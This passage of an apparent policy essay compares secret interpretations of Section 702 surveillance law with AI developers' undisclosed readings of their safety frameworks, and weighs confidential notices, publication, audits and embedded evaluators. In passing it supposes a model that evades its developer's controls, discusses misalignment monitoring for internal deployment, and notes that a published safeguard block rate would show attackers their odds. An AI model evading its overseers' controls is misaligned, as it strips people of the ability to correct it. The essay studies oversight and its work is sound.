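Nobody outside the classified system can check Wyden's claim. Elizabeth Goitein told *Mother Jones* that he had been right when he gave similar warnings before, and his 2011 warning about the Patriot Act supports her account. His record is a good reason to believe an important interpretation exists, but it does not show that the interpretation is wrong.

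It is also unclear whether section 402 applies. If the FISC adopted the interpretation in a significant ruling after the act passed, the government should have published a redacted version or a summary. The government had no such duty if the interpretation came from the OLC or an agency's lawyers. "Opinion" could describe a document from either the court or the OLC. A law that covers only court rulings gives officials a reason to settle awkward questions among their own lawyers when they can.

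### Why redaction worked and the deadline did not

Congress was right to define the duty to disclose by a ruling's legal significance. Officials have released Section 702 rulings under that standard, with enough of the reasoning left unredacted for readers to understand what the court had approved and criticised. In 2026 the government could have released a summary to provide at least minimal information, but it did not.

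Section 402 sets no penalty for an official who misses the publication deadline. By contrast, WBJB's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that an internet company that refuses to hand over messages under Section 702 risks a fine of $250,000 a day. At that rate, fines for the delay from 13 September to 4 December would have totaled $20.5 million.

Congress also gave the job of publishing to officials who might suffer from publication. Clayton and Blanche had to review a ruling that criticised the agencies and that Blanche's department was appealing. In November both men joined the CIA director in asking Congress to restore Section 702. This was a poor arrangement even if both men acted in good faith, because each had reasons to treat delay as harmless.

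A right to sue might help, but a judge's deadline does not guarantee prompt disclosure. In a separate lawsuit over FBI violations of Section 702, Boasberg gave the bureau until 10 April 2026 to process 28 pages of records. The Cato Institute (2026), which brought the case, says the FBI missed that date too.

Congress has stronger tools than a letter. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* explains that the House Intelligence Committee can vote to disclose classified information. If the president objects within five days, the committee can refer the matter to the full House. Congress can also pass a law directing the release of a particular document.

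Its other source of pressure, the renewal itself, was weaker than it looked. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June after the House rejected a short extension. The unpublished March ruling kept collection going, because the law lets the court's yearly approval run its full term. Clayton testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The administration could therefore let the statute expire for a time while continuing the surveillance and keeping the ruling secret.

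That approval expires in mid-March 2027, but supporters of the programme want to renew Section 702 sooner by attaching it to the annual defence bill. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warning that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". If the current Congress acts first, it will again renew a surveillance law before the public can read how a court has interpreted that law.

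## How could developers' interpretations be disclosed?

A developer could tell a regulator in confidence how it interprets its safety framework. It could also publish the interpretation before any model relies on it, publish it with sensitive parts removed, or open its records to an outside auditor who reports disagreements. Several recent proposals would give outsiders more access to AI companies, but most of them focus on how dangerous the models are or whether a company follows its rules, with much less on how the company interprets those rules.

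### Four designs

Suppose a framework requires monitoring before "large-scale" internal use of a model. On 1 March the company decides that "large-scale" means more than 5,000 machines. On 1 April it plans to expand from 1,000 machines to 4,000, without monitoring.

| Design | Who sees the reading | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential notice | The regulator | March | The regulator can object before the expansion |
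| Advance publication | Everyone | March | Anyone can object before the expansion |
| Publication with redactions | Everyone sees the rule; the regulator sees the rest | March | Critics can judge most of the reasoning |
| Outside audit | The auditor, then readers of its report | Whenever the audit takes place | Readers learn that the auditor disagrees |

A confidential notice to the regulator is the easiest design for a company to accept, but the regulator would have to spot any problem without outside help. The objections to OpenAI's reading of its misalignment rule came from a watchdog group, an advocacy lawyer and a former employee, none of whom would have seen a confidential notice.

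Advance publication would have let those critics object while OpenAI could still change course. The company has to publish its reading before the first use that depends on it. For a safeguard on internal use, that may be weeks before the public release. The duty would also need a limit, or staff would have to announce every trivial choice of meaning. It could cover only readings that decide whether a threshold, test or safeguard applies.

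The company could redact the figure of 5,000, which might reveal something about its computing capacity. It could still publish that it counts machines, not users, and that the planned expansion falls below its limit. An auditor could see the figure and report that 4,000 machines already looks large-scale, but if the audit took place in December, the company would by then have run the model without monitoring for eight months.

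### Compliance reviews and audits

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes the proposal that deals most directly with unclear wording. It proposes that an independent party check whether a company follows its own framework, and distinguishes this from a review of whether the framework is good enough.

Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that important commitments may be "subjective or open to interpretation", which could make a review very easy to pass. A reviewer might spend a long time defining such a commitment, or report that there was too little information to judge compliance. They suggest requiring reviewers to point out the commitments that need clearer definitions.

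One of their methods is to turn the framework into a list of controls, which are specific measures a reviewer can check for. "Large-scale internal deployment" might become "monitoring is running before staff use a model on more than 1,000 machines". Whoever writes that control has interpreted the clause by choosing a threshold. But even in the most demanding version of the proposal, the company would publish only a summary of the review and share the detailed results privately, so the public might never see that threshold.

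*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to have deeper access, including to governance records and staff. Auditors would compare a company's practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and everyone else might get a redacted version. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the lower levels auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and the two highest are not yet feasible.

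The summary of that proposal covers compliance and risk but does not mention interpretations. Two of its principles would still help: auditors should be able to set their own criteria, and their findings should state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. An auditor could therefore write that a company had complied, assuming that "large-scale" means more than 5,000 machines. Readers would learn the definition, and the finding would lapse if the company changed it.

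Outside reviewers have already published disagreements with companies that gave them access. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, it criticised the size and framing of a survey about use of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, a kind of limit Brundage and colleagues recommend. But METR disputed Anthropic's evidence, and a reviewer would have to see a company's definition before disputing it in the same way.

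### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

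Unnamed sources told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. OpenAI had held that power in June, when its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

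On 15 October, Anthropic announced considerably better terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees would work inside the company and could publish findings on its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted material.

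The reported terms do not mention interpretations, though "practices" could include how Anthropic reads its policy. A more serious obstacle is that METR cannot see legally privileged material, broadly confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice. If Anthropic's lawyers defined "significantly help" only in their advice, METR might not be able to read the definition. Anthropic could avoid this by putting the final definition in an ordinary record for its safety staff and keeping only the advice behind it private.

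Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The company's policy on these weapons uses the loose phrase "significantly help". Another evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, has a potential conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

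OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them but noted that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The evaluations therefore cover risk, but not OpenAI's compliance with its commitments or its interpretation of them. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest to an exception because it would include information on how test results affect model release decisions.

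Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research could learn of an interpretation and be unable to report it. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that "everyone here takes large-scale to mean 5,000 machines", but no document contained the number and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose only the refusal and how it limits the findings. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

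### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The reported terms do not mention how the companies interpret their commitments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

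OpenAI therefore counts assessments as a contribution to the accord even when they do not check compliance. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works without asking whether the company was right to exempt a particular model from it.

Checking a company's interpretations is in some ways easier than testing how its AI systems behave, which evaluators already do. Companies and evaluators told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. But an auditor can compare a company's definition with the published rule, and check whether staff have applied it consistently, without better tests.

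### An illustration of a disclosure

OpenAI could have disclosed its reading of the misalignment rule for GPT-5.3-Codex on one page. The document below is an illustration that OpenAI never published. The quoted text and the two readings are real, and the reasons come from the dispute described earlier. The entries marked "invented" are examples of what a company might write.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
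| Text | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025, High cybersecurity: protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Reading adopted | The safeguard applies only if a High model also has long-range autonomy |
| Reading rejected | The safeguard applies to every High model in large-scale internal use |
| Main reason for the adopted reading | The table describes this danger only "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" |
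| Main reason against it | The column that lists safeguards contains no such condition |
| Who decided | The Safety Advisory Group, with one member dissenting; approved by the chief executive (invented) |
| Date | 8 December 2025, before large-scale internal use (invented) |
| Models affected | GPT-5.3-Codex and later High cyber models, until OpenAI withdraws this notice (invented) |
| Withheld from the public | The number of machines that counts as large-scale; the regulator has it (invented) |
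| What would reopen the question | A model pursues a goal for 24 hours without human direction; a model evades OpenAI's controls; OpenAI adopts a formal test of autonomy (invented) |

The notice covers only the interpretation. OpenAI would still report its finding on the model's autonomy in the system card.

If OpenAI had published a notice in December, the Midas Project could have objected about two months before the release, while OpenAI still had time to install the safeguards or amend the rule. The notice's date would also have helped OpenAI answer the suspicion that it had invented the condition to clear a finished model. The notice would have stayed in force for later models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking.

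The last row might have been the hardest for OpenAI to write, because the company had no robust test of autonomy. It would have had to decide in advance what evidence would change its mind. The July attack on Hugging Face, which took more than a day, would have met the first two conditions in the illustration. But such conditions are easy to choose with hindsight, and a real notice from 2025 might have listed less useful ones.

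*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar for risk decisions generally. It proposes that the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary US government standard, require "transparent documentation of risk trade-off decisions and their rationale". It does not ask companies to record the interpretations they rejected, which matters because such a record shows readers that the company had a choice.

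### Trade secrets

Companies could object that their interpretations are trade secrets. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that almost any information can meet the legal definition if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy makes it commercially valuable. A testing method could qualify, and so could the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability.

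Developers would have a weak claim to keeping most interpretations secret. A competitor gains almost nothing by learning that OpenAI requires a safeguard only for models with long-range autonomy, and OpenAI published that reading itself. The evidence behind a reading may be more valuable. For example, if a company defines "significantly help" using a cheap new test, a rival might copy the test from the definition.

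Hattingh proposed two changes to draft laws in four US states. The first would stop companies from redacting trade secrets that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. The second would let the attorney general contest a redaction. The company could then defend it or suggest another way to inform the public. If these rules also covered interpretations, a company might be able to hide how its new test works but not the score it treats as "significant".

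Forcing companies to disclose trade secrets also raises a constitutional difficulty, because US courts treat trade secrets as property and a state that forces a company to reveal them may have to pay compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could publish pesticide data the company had submitted after the law stopped promising secrecy, but not data it had submitted under that promise. Hattingh concludes that states should limit trade secret protection before AI companies can reasonably expect it to be absolute.

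### Information useful to attackers

Publishing some interpretations could help people who want to misuse a model. Suppose a company decides that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" cyber risk if they stop 95% of disguised requests for forbidden help. If it published that figure, attackers would learn that about one attempt in 20 may succeed. If it also named the types of request that most often succeed, they would know which to try first.

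This is a good reason to withhold test details and sometimes figures, but a poor one to withhold the reading in OpenAI's misalignment dispute, which concerned when a duty applied. An attacker might learn from that reading that OpenAI had not protected a model against misalignment, but would still have to get into OpenAI's systems to exploit this.

Sharing secrets with auditors also creates risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR has disclosed two incidents of its own this year. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and attackers later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Companies can reduce these risks by logging which files reviewers open or letting them read documents only in a secure room. An interpretation is also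 safer to share than most of what auditors ask for, because it may fit on one page and contain no code or model weights.

### Legal exposure

A dated notice could become evidence against the company. If GPT-5.3-Codex had caused serious harm inside OpenAI, the injured party's lawyer would have pointed to the entry for "reading rejected" and argued that the company knew of a safer option. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review can help establish negligence if it shows a company knew of a danger and did not respond properly.

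Kierans and colleagues reply that good records can reduce a responsible company's liability. US courts ask whether a company behaved reasonably, and matching its competitors' behavior is not enough. In 1932 a court faulted the owners of a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk. A developer that recorded why it had rejected a safer reading could use the record to show it had considered the cost. Kierans and colleagues also cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records can significantly reduce liability in the nuclear industry.

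That evidence may not carry over to AI, where courts have had few chances to decide what counts as reasonable. And records help only if the reasons in them are good. A company that rejected a safeguard just to meet a release date would be right to fear disclosure, but that is a poor reason to let it keep the decision secret.

### Candid advice

Staff may also write less candidly if they expect outsiders to read their work. A safety researcher might hesitate to call a rule ambiguous if critics could later quote her. As with government legal opinions, this is a better reason to keep drafts confidential than to withhold final decisions.

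Recent events at OpenAI suggest that staff have other reasons to keep quiet. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed this account.

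A published notice could make candour easier if it gave only the company's final reading, the main reasons for it and the body that decided. Staff could still argue privately, and the notice could record that somebody dissented without naming the person. An auditor would then have the company's official reading without persuading a nervous employee to reveal it.

### Would companies write vaguer rules?

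A duty to disclose definitions could push companies towards clauses that need none, such as "internal deployment where we consider protection appropriate".

Companies already have some reason to keep their commitments vague. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks may be better at helping a company improve its own practices than at helping outsiders hold it to account. Disclosure would make the frameworks even less useful to outsiders if it gave companies a reason to prefer vague wording to precise wording.

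Legislators could reduce the incentive by applying the duty to discretionary clauses too. Whenever a company decided that protection was not "appropriate", it would have to publish the decision and its reasons, so vague wording would save it no work. Homewood and colleagues also suggest replacing optional clauses with specific conditions. For instance, a company would list the circumstances in which it must consult outside experts, instead of writing that it "may". But with both measures in place, a company could still remove a commitment altogether unless the law set a minimum standard.

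### Who should settle a dispute?

Disclosure lets critics object to a company's reading, but somebody still has to decide whether they are right. At present, a company can continue with its own reading until a court rules against it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under California's SB 53.

An auditor could decide quickly and would know the company well, but companies usually choose their auditors and often pay them. Two auditors might also interpret the same words differently. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body working to government-approved standards. It could discipline a careless auditor, but it would not necessarily decide what a company's rule means.

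A regulator is better placed to decide, because it does not depend on the company for work and could apply one meaning across the industry. It should hear from the company and from at least one party who argues for the stricter reading, then publish its reasons. The company could appeal to a court. Until the regulator decides, the stricter reading could apply if both readings are reasonable, much as courts interpret ambiguous contract terms against the drafter. This would sometimes delay a harmless model, so the regulator would need the power to grant exceptions quickly.

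Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic but cannot require the company to adopt another reading.

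### Readings known only to the company and its regulator

Confidential notices to a regulator could recreate part of the problem with secret readings of surveillance law. Suppose a company tells the regulator that it reads "large-scale" as more than 5,000 machines, and the regulator does not reply. The company might treat the silence as approval and apply that number for years. If somebody later sued, the company could argue that the state had known about its reading. The public would still see only the word "large-scale", and the regulator might accept a different number from a second company.

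Disclosing an interpretation privately to a regulator would be better than keeping it in a memo that nobody outside the company had seen, because the regulator could object. But it would resemble the early phone records orders, which judges approved after hearing only from the government. A regulator that had accepted an interpretation might also be reluctant to admit its mistake.

Three rules would reduce the danger. The regulator's silence would not count as approval. A public register would list the clause and date of every confidential notice, so that outsiders knew a reading existed and could ask about it. A confidential reading would lapse after, say, 180 days unless the company published it, with redactions if necessary, or the regulator publicly explained why it had to stay secret. A company that missed the deadline would have to follow the stricter reading, whereas section 402 has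 no penalty for delay.
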